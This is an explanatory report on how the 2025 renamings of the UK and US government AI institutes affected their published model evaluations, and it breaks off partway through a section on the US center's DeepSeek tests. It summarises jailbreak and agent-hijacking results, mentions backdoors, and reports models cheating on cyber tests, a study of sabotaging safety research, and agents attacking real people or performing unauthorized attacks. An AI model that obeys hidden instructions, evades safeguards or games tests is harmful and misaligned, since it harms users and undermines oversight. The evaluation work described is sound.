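# How the 2025 changes at the US and UK AI institutes affected what they publish about AI models

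## What were the two institutes, and what changed in 2025?

The UK and US governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institutes were created to test the most capable AI models for serious dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. In 2025 each government renamed its institute and said it would emphasize national security. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or the US center) on 3 June. The US center took a third name in autumn 2026.

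Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model, so their findings matter only if somebody else acts on them. The institutes can share findings privately with developers, ministers and allied governments. Everyone else depends on what the institutes publish or what a developer passes on.

### What the institutes were for

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had formed earlier in 2023 under the investor Ian Hogarth. Hogarth still chaired the institute when it was renamed. The government's founding paper gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

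The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST set it up after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the institute worked with more than 200 universities, companies and allies on benchmarks for assessing risk and guidance on good practice. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden AI Safety Institute to create new innovation centre* (2025) describes its task as creating measures that businesses could use to test AI systems before public launch.

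Both institutes test models by agreement with developers. Biden's order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, but it did not give the US institute power to demand models for testing. President Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast noted. The US position hardened in June 2026, when Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register. The order specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The UK institute also has no legal power to compel developers to provide models.

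This arrangement affects what the institutes can test, depending on the kind of model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access. The developer of an *open-weight model* releases the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Once an open-weight model is released, an institute can test it without permission. A *pre-deployment test*, which takes place before a model's public release, requires the developer's cooperation, and the developer can attach conditions.

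Much of the testing concerns *safeguards*, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They include training the model to refuse and screening questions and answers with filters. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. *Agent hijacking* is an attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as reading a user's email. The attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task.

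When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document describing the model's capabilities, risks and tests. Companies sometimes include a summary of what an institute found, so a government finding can become public in the developer's words without the institute publishing anything.

### The UK change of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), tied the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

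The announcement had two practical parts. The first was a new criminal misuse team inside the institute, which would work with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The second was closer work with defense and intelligence bodies. The institute was to assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The government also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic that day, but a different unit had negotiated it, and it covered the use of AI in public services and the economy.

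In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias, and that they were scientists, not politicians. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that oversees the department. He said the department would handle bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organizations adopt AI responsibly.

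The UK government said that very little of this was new. In its press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth added that its focus had been on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, went further and described the new name as a better match for the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". Judging by the documents, that is a little overstated. The founding paper of 2023 included effects on society among the things to evaluate, and it named biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The 2025 documents dropped those subjects, but they don't contradict Kyle's assurance about the weapons and cyber work.

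"Loss of control" remained a subject of discussion, though the new name might have excluded it. Researchers use the term for the possibility that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, without any criminal or hostile state behind it. The press release does not mention this risk. But in Munich, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic, and he raised the subject again in the letter to Onwurah, citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

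In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He then said that the government could not discuss these results publicly but would share them with allies. It is unclear whether "these results" covers every test or only tests of models from other countries, since he had just praised American companies for taking security risks seriously. The written statement to Parliament kept the promise to share research with allies but dropped the remark about the public. The letter to Onwurah repeated the instruction to test but did not mention sharing. Across all three, ministers appear to want more models tested but make no commitment to publish the results.

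The same speech is also an example of a government reporting findings without a model report. Kyle told the conference that models had reached PhD level on chemistry and biology question sets for the first time in 2024, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to evade its safeguards. He named no model or developer.

### The US change of June 2025

Kyle had stressed continuity, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the American change as a break and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only as part of the old institute's name. But the center stayed within NIST, where Lutnick gave it six duties and it became the industry's main point of contact in the federal government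 for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

The first duty is technical guidance. The center develops guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards. This is closest to the old institute's work.

The center's second duty is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate this work on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favors dangers that a test can show today over those that researchers expect from later systems. The American list omits loss of control, which Kyle had kept on the British one. Unclassified evaluations do not depend on state secrets, but their results can still be confidential if the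 company that supplied the model asked for that.

The third duty is to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries. The center evaluates the capabilities of both, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and assesses the state of international competition.

The fourth covers security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, such as writing faulty code only when a request contains a certain phrase. Lutnick's text mentions backdoors and covert behavior only in connection with adversaries' models, although American models could have them too.

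The fifth duty is to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations. The sixth is to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international AI standards. This sixth duty is in tension with testing, because a body that has to defend American products against foreign regulators has a reason to be careful about publishing their faults, though Lutnick did not tell it to withhold anything.

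Reporters disagreed mildly about the scale of the change. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, judged that the renamed body's main role looked more or less the same, since it would still evaluate capabilities and vulnerabilities. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift in focus towards the potential of commercial systems, alongside continued evaluation of their safety. Both readings fit the six duties, which still include evaluation but focus more on rivals, both in what is evaluated and why.

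None of the six duties requires the center to publish anything. An instruction to publish came a month later in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as a policy agenda of nearly a hundred federal actions. One was for the Commerce Department, acting through the center, to study frontier models from China and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of how far they follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship. The plan did not include a similar instruction to publish evaluations of American frontier models.

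### The mandates side by side

The table compares the two institutes' earlier aims with those ministers gave them during 2025. The last column marks the rows that relate to what the public can read.

| Body and subject | Before the change | After the change | Bears on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: risks | Weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, with bias and discrimination also on the list | Weapons, cyber-attacks, crime and loss of control; no focus on bias or free speech | Yes, it removes a subject and adds one |
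| UK: models | Frontier models, mostly with the developers' cooperation | Models of any origin, open or closed | Yes, it widens the choice of models |
| UK: results | Some published, some kept private | To be shared with allies; Kyle ruled out public discussion of at least some | Yes, directly |
| UK: partners | Government, companies and researchers | The same, with more emphasis on defense, cyber security and the Home Office | Yes, because defense work is often secret |
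| US: risks | Risks of AI systems in general | "Demonstrable risks", mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Yes, it narrows the subjects |
| US: models | Mainly American models, by voluntary agreement | American models by voluntary agreement, and adversaries' models | Yes, it adds a group that needs no agreement if the weights are open |
| US: results | No fixed duty to publish test results | Evaluations of Chinese frontier models to be published "as appropriate" | Yes, directly |
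| US: standards | Benchmarks and guidance on good practice | Guidelines and voluntary standards | Little |
| US: foreign policy | Cooperation with allied governments | Resistance to foreign regulation of American technology | Indirectly |

The British instructions extend testing to more models and contain little that favors publishing. The American instructions clearly favor publishing about models from China, a US rival. Chinese developers also release many of their strongest models with open weights, so the American center can test and report on them without an agreement. It needs an agreement with the company before it can do the same for an unreleased American model.

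### The third American name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that it covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. For legal purposes SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, and Dickey, a privacy lawyer, noted in *AI by any other name?* that existing definitions stay as they are for now. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

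By the afternoon of 30 September, the day after the order, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence*. The US center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST gives no date for that change on the center's own page, but the new name follows from the order of 29 September. The name also now puts "innovation" before "standards". NIST still uses "AI" and "CAISI" in news items on the same page, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in early December that some federal agencies had not dropped the old term.

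The current version lists the same six duties as Lutnick's June 2025 text, in the same order. It replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout and keeps the phrase "demonstrable risks" and the lines on adversary systems, backdoors and foreign regulation. The only other difference is that it refers to "NIST staff" where Lutnick's text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on standards. That change may be a matter of internal organization, and it has no visible bearing on the testing of models.

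The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, four months before the renaming, probably matters more to the center's work, although it did not change the six duties. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber security agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, in consultation with NIST's parent department. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, under terms that can include confidentiality and nondisclosure. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but the order has no provision for publishing them.

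## What did the institutes publish about models in 2024?

UK AISI published the first results in May 2024. Its post *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* scored five publicly available language models, identified only by colors such as Red and Purple. Several did about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, and simple jailbreaks worked on every model whose safeguards the institute attacked.

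### The two joint reports

On 19 November 2024 the UK and US AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI and US AISI) jointly published test results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. On 18 December they did the same for o1, from OpenAI, also an American company. Each time they published a short summary on the web and a long technical report. The report on the upgraded Sonnet is 47 pages long (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and the one on o1 is 34 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

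The institutes tested both models before deployment but published the results only after release. The first report came out four weeks after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet, and the second came out 13 days after OpenAI released o1. The companies saw the initial findings before release, but customers and outside researchers did not.

The institutes had access to each model for what they called a limited period. Staff first ran trial tests on a separate set of tasks, read the model's attempts and fixed any prompts or software that were holding it back. Then they ran the full tests. Outside biology, most capability tests ran the model as an agent. Software sent the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the output. This repeated until the model finished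 or reached its step limit.

Each institute ran its own tests, so a joint report is really two sets of findings side by side.

| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory research skills | Findings withheld |
| Cyber-attacks | Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private |
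| Software and AI development | Nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public test of machine-learning engineering | 14 groups of tasks, including some on general reasoning |
| Safeguards (upgraded Sonnet only) | Four jailbreaks, tried on a public set of harmful requests | Jailbreaks tried on public and private sets of harmful requests, including tasks for agents |

The hacking challenges follow the capture-the-flag format, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten tries at each challenge, and the headline score counted a challenge as solved if any try succeeded. The institutes reasoned that a real user can often check whether an attempt has worked and try again. The UK institute wrote most of its challenges privately because a model may have seen public ones, and their solutions, during training.

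Government security bodies were already helping with this work before either institute changed its name. For the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency reviewed the models' hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were, and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. In Britain, the Home Office suggested questions for a private set of 115 requests for help with crime. The partnerships that ministers stressed in 2025 therefore had at least a small-scale precedent.

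### Comparisons with other models and with people

A score on a new test means little by itself, so the institutes ran the same tests on models that people could already use. This let them see how much a new model added to what was already available to someone with bad intentions. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and later compared o1 with all four of these models. For the November tests, the institutes adapted their agent software mainly to Anthropic's models. They defended this as the cautious choice because it made them less likely to miss a real advance, but it could also create differences between models that were unrelated to ability.

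The comparison with people worked differently in each subject. For biology, LAB-Bench had collected answers from PhD-level experts. The experts could skip questions, but the US institute made the models answer every one, so it scored each question the experts had skipped as a random guess. The experts had also used software tools on two of the five question sets, and the US institute gave the models a programming environment with biology packages for the same two.

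Comparisons with human ability were less precise in cyber security. Cybench records how long the first team took to solve each challenge in the original competition, and the institutes acknowledged that this was only a rough guide to what typical people can do. The UK institute had experts rate its challenges on a scale that ran from "technical non-expert" to well-resourced nation state. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. Almost all the challenges were at the two lowest working levels, and none tested the skills of a state attacker. The challenges could therefore show that a model was catching up with junior staff, but not that it matched an intelligence service.

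### What a reader could learn

The findings are fairly modest. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of the Cybench challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge in 40. A month later, o1 solved 45%, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* attributes the gain to three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. In biology, the upgraded Sonnet scored well below the experts on three of the five sets of questions, but with software tools it did slightly better than they did at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

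The most striking results came from the safeguard tests. When the UK institute put harmful agent tasks, on subjects such as fraud and terrorism, into a simple template, the upgraded Sonnet's compliance rate rose from 12.9% to 84.4%. The US institute also got past the safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were mostly already public. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

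The cyber section of the December report on o1 gives the model's score on apprentice-level challenges as 46% in the opening summary but 36% in the detailed results. The web summary also has 36%, which is probably right. The upgraded Sonnet's score at that level was 36% in the November report and 46% in the December one, although Anthropic had not replaced the model in between. There were only 13 or 14 challenges at this level, so one or two extra successes are enough to produce a gap of that size. o1's 36% therefore ties with Sonnet's November score but is below its December score.

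### No verdict on safety

Neither report gives an overall judgment. The institutes wrote that nobody should take their results as a sign of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release", because the tests covered a few subjects at one point in time, the methods were still changing, and a full assessment of risk would need other kinds of evidence. They expected users to get more out of the models than the institutes had, because users would have longer to experiment. The scores may also understate what the models could do because the testing cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks.

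According to the o1 report, the version that OpenAI supplied also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes worked around these faults but made no claims about how other versions would perform.

The institutes gave no verdict, but the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, did. Its commentary *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* concluded that the Sonnet results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The safeguard results support this conclusion, since both institutes got past the safeguards without much difficulty. The biology results support it less, because the US institute tested ordinary laboratory research and stated that it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons.

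In its May post, the UK institute likewise declined to call any model safe or unsafe. Neither institute had ever issued a safety rating, so the public did not lose one when both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

### What the institutes left out

The largest gap is in biology. According to both reports, the UK institute was not releasing its findings "at this time", and neither report includes a reason. Withholding them may well have been prudent, but the only public evidence on these two models' biological risk therefore comes from the US institute's multiple-choice questions, a few of which were converted to open-answer questions for o1.

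The institutes also replaced the details of their jailbreaks with labels such as "Known Attack #1". This is reasonable because a working jailbreak would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The o1 report has no section on safeguards and does not explain why. One possible reason is that the institutes had an early version without its full protections, so testing them would have shown little about the product OpenAI was about to sell. Neither report gives the length of the testing period in days or describes what the developer changed in response to the findings.

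Many other tests never became public. The UK institute announced in its third progress report that it had begun pre-deployment testing, and in May 2024 it promised to "share more in due course". Officials said that by November it had tested 16 models in a year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). The results described above cover at most seven models, five of them unnamed.

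Some of the rest became public in other ways. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Two people with knowledge of the test told the magazine that it had found no significant new risks. Anthropic wrote in its model card for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the institute had also tested that model before its release in June 2024 and had shared the results with the US institute. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quoted the card at the time. The post's author suspected that the institute had received only shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Without a report from the institute, there was no good way to check this guess.

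In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore also tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on existing benchmarks for mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual ability. NIST described the exercise as a pilot to teach the three bodies how to run tests together, and acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy by then to distinguish between strong models. The exercise provided almost no information about Llama's risks.

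### The hijacking post of January 2025

The US institute last published test results for a particular model under its old name in a technical post on agent hijacking, dated 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. NIST revised the page in December 2025, and it now appears as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The catalog entry for the accompanying software, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, still lists the US AI Safety Institute as its creator.

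The institute again used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested the model on AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich had built. In this test, an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings, workplace chat and banking. A hijacking counts as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's hidden instruction.

The upgraded Sonnet was one of the most resistant models that had been tested on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Staff from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%, and the attacks also worked in the other three settings. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

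The post is mainly about testing methods, and its point is that a good score against old attacks can be falsely reassuring. Since the institute tried its new attacks on only one model, the 81% does not show whether competing models were better or worse. But the finding was specific and concerned a named American product then on sale. The institute also published its additions to the test for others to use. It had added tasks that security officials would recognize, such as running an attacker's program on the user's computer and stealing all of a user's files.

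The next model test results in CAISI's list of news items are from an evaluation of models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

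## How many model reports has each institute published since, and on whose models?

The UK institute published seven model reports between its renaming in February 2025 and 5 December 2026, and the US center has published five since June 2025. They wrote one of these together, so there are eleven separate reports. Before the changes, each had published only two, both joint. All five of the US center's reports are on Chinese models, while five of the UK institute's seven are on American ones.

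### The counting rule

A *model report* here is a publication whose main purpose is to give test results for one or more named models. This excludes the UK institute's May 2024 post, which did not name the models it tested. It also excludes the US post on agent hijacking and the 2024 pilot with Singapore, because both were mainly about how to test. A blog post and the technical paper behind it count as one report.

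The UK count comes from AISI's list of posts as of 25 November 2026, plus two posts from the first days of December. AISI leaves the date off many of its cyber posts but lists all posts in date order, so the table's dates for those posts are based on the posts listed next to them. "Unclear" in the fifth column means AISI's summary does not give the timing of the tests.

| Date | Publisher | Models reported on | Developer and country | Tested before or after release | Domains | Joint or single |
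|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sept 2025 | US center | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | After | General ability, cyber, security, censorship, cost, adoption | Single |
| 26 Nov 2025 | UK institute | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, US | Before, for Opus 4.5 | Alignment | Single |
| 12 Dec 2025 | US center | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | After | General ability, cyber, censorship, adoption | Single |
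| 7–20 Apr 2026 | UK institute | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, US | No general release at the time | Cyber | Single |
| 28 Apr–5 May 2026 | UK institute | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, US | Unclear | Cyber | Single |
| 1 May 2026 | US center | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | After | General ability, cyber, cost | Single |
| 7–21 July 2026 | UK institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai and DeepSeek, China | After | Cyber | Single |
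| 17 July 2026 | US center | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | After | General ability, cyber, biology safeguards, security | Single |
| 23 July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | After, but before the weights were due | Cyber | Joint |
| 28 Sept 2026 | UK institute | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Before | Unauthorized attacks in simulated cyber tests | Single |
| 1 Dec 2026 | UK institute | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, US | Unclear | Cyber | Single |

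"General ability" covers subjects such as software engineering, science and mathematics. "Alignment" means whether a model does what its developers and users intend. None of the seven UK reports is about chemistry or biology, although the institute tested models on both in 2024.

Each entry counts as one report, though they differ a lot in length. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking is one web page with a table and a chart, while CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long.

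### When the reports came out

After the joint report on o1 in December 2024, the US body published no model report for nine months and the UK institute published none for eleven. Both gaps began before the name changes, by about two months for the UK institute and more than five months for the US body.

The UK institute's reports are also bunched together. It published one in the almost 14 months after its renaming, then six between April and early December 2026. In March 2026, it would have seemed to have nearly stopped reporting on named models.

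A pause in testing probably also explains some of the gap in AISI's cyber reports between 23 July and 1 December. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. AISI disclosed that incident in August and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. Its September report on GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this explanation, since the institute ran those tests entirely in simulation.

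NIST's pages show no model report from the US center since 23 July 2026, but this is weak evidence that the center has stopped publishing them. In late November, the newest evaluation on NIST's page for the center was of GLM-5.2. That page omitted the Kimi K3 report, which came out six days after the GLM-5.2 evaluation and was on another NIST list by mid-August, so it could be missing other reports too. Even if the center has published nothing since, the gap had reached 135 days by 5 December, shorter than the 140 days between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

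*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had told the center to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models. The center published two more reports the next month, both on Chinese models.

### Whose models

All five of the US center's reports cover Chinese developers, with two on DeepSeek, two on Moonshot AI and one on Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Five reports is a small sample, but if the center had been equally likely to pick an American or a Chinese developer each time, there would have been a 1 in 32 chance of all five being Chinese.

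These reports include some scores for American models, for comparison. For its first report, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models to chart ability over time in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center picks the models and tests to show how a Chinese system compares, and it draws its conclusions about that system.

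The US center tested each model after its release, and did not need a developer's agreement to test the open-weight ones. Kimi K3 was slightly different because UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July 2026, after Moonshot released the model on 16 July but before 27 July, the date by which it had promised the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

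The center has also become faster at publishing. CAISI published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after Moonshot released the model. Its GLM-5.2 report came out 31 days after release, although CAISI (2026) had finished the assessment in 22 days. Its Kimi K3 report came out after a week.

The UK institute's reports on American models cover only two companies, with three reports on OpenAI's models and two on Anthropic's. It has published none on models from Google, Meta or xAI, though AISI's list includes a December 2025 announcement of a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute said it expected to test other labs' frontier models in future. It first covered Chinese models in July 2026, with two reports on three models.

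For two reports, AISI stated that it had tested a model before release. One included an early version of Opus 4.5, and the other was *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which concerns attacks that reach a target through software it relies on. Developers can also give AISI access that ordinary customers do not have. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

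This makes the UK list dependent on two companies' continued cooperation. In late September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. The December report on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI's cooperation continued or soon resumed. Anthropic's is harder to judge, because the institute's last report on an Anthropic model was AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April.

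### What a looser rule would change

Some posts contain a good deal about how current models behaved in tests but have a trend, a method or an incident as their main subject. A looser rule would include them, and would add about eight to the UK institute's total:

- a comparison of seven models on simulated networks, from February or March 2026
- a study of whether models would sabotage safety research (27 April)
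- a post on how fast cyber abilities are growing, which Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates to 13 May
- a post on cheating in cyber tests (21 July)
- the August report on the incident during cyber testing
- an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorized attack in that incident (23 October)
- a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools (26 October)
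- AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-deployment tests (2 December)

On the US side, the same rule would add two research posts that NIST lists, one on models that cheat in agent tests and one on competitions to attack AI systems. For the earlier period, it would add the pilot with Singapore to both institutes' counts, the May 2024 post to the UK's and the hijacking post to the US's.

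| Body | Before renaming, strict rule | Since renaming, strict rule | Before renaming, looser rule | Since renaming, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2 | 7 | 4 | about 15 |
| US body | 2 | 5 | 4 | about 7 |

Under both rules, each body has published more since its renaming, and the UK institute has published more than the US center. The size of the difference depends heavily on the rule. Also counting every post that tried a new benchmark, jailbreak or research tool on current models would bring the UK total above 20. A stricter count could leave out the July post on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it is about how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Kimi K3 would then be the only Chinese model with a UK report.

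Neither institute's total includes its accounts of working with American developers, because these describe a collaboration more than they report on a model. AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, and CAISI lists a similar item from that summer or early autumn.

### Did joint reports become fewer?

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They published two joint reports that year and no more until the one on Kimi K3, 19 months later. It is the only joint report under either body's new name.

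Joint reports fell only from two to one. The agreement was 14 months old when the US institute was renamed, and another 18 months had passed by early December 2026. If three reports were published at random times across those 32 months, at least two would land in the first 14 about 40% of the time. The calculation is crude, because joint tests depend on when companies release models and on whether both institutes have staff free, but it shows that the drop could easily be due to chance.

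The share of joint reports is firmer evidence of a change. Both model reports published before the renamings were joint, but only one of the eleven published since has been. The institutes published separate reports on GLM-5.2 in July 2026, at most ten days apart, and on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US center in May and the UK institute in July. The US center's interest in Chinese models and the UK institute's interest in American ones therefore do not fully explain why so few reports are joint.

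One publication could shorten the 19-month gap. On 17 July 2025, AISI posted *International joint testing exercise: Agentic testing*, about testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. In its summary, AISI says the aim is to improve testing methods, and names neither a model nor the other participants. Under the strict rule, neither this exercise nor the 2024 pilot is a model report. Under the looser rule, the exercise could count as a joint UK-US publication if the US center took part, and the longest gap would then be 12 months instead of 19.

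## What did the US center find when it turned to Chinese models?

The US center's first report on a Chinese developer, in September 2025, was almost entirely unfavorable. The center found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones, easier to misuse, more expensive to run and more likely to repeat Chinese government positions. Its later findings were more mixed. By July 2026 it had found that one DeepSeek model was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent, and that a Z.ai model resisted every publicly known hijacking attack the center tried. The center had also stopped publishing results on two of its original subjects, political slant and adoption.

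### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Thirteen of them measured performance in subjects such as hacking, programming and science. Some of the 19 were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. All three DeepSeek models are open-weight, but only one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is, and this difference matters for nearly every result.

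The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark, but the margin varied by subject. On Cybench, the public set of hacking challenges that the US institute had used in 2024, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. The gap was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, where Opus 4 scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%. V3.1 did better than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in a table that CAISI published in December.

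Part of GPT-5's lead on Cybench may not reflect hacking skill. CAISI later reviewed records of its tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online. It found no such cases for R1, R1-0528 or Opus 4. Three cases among 40 challenges could account for at most 7.5 percentage points of the lead, so GPT-5 would still have been far ahead.

**Agent hijacking.** The center adapted its tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated test that the US institute had used in its January 2025 post, and recorded whether each model, working as an agent, tried to do what the hidden instructions asked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, gives the rates from the center's evaluation:

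| What the agent tried to do | DeepSeek R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4, average | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the user's login credentials | 37% | 4% | 27% |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| Download or run malware | 49% | 4% | 28% |

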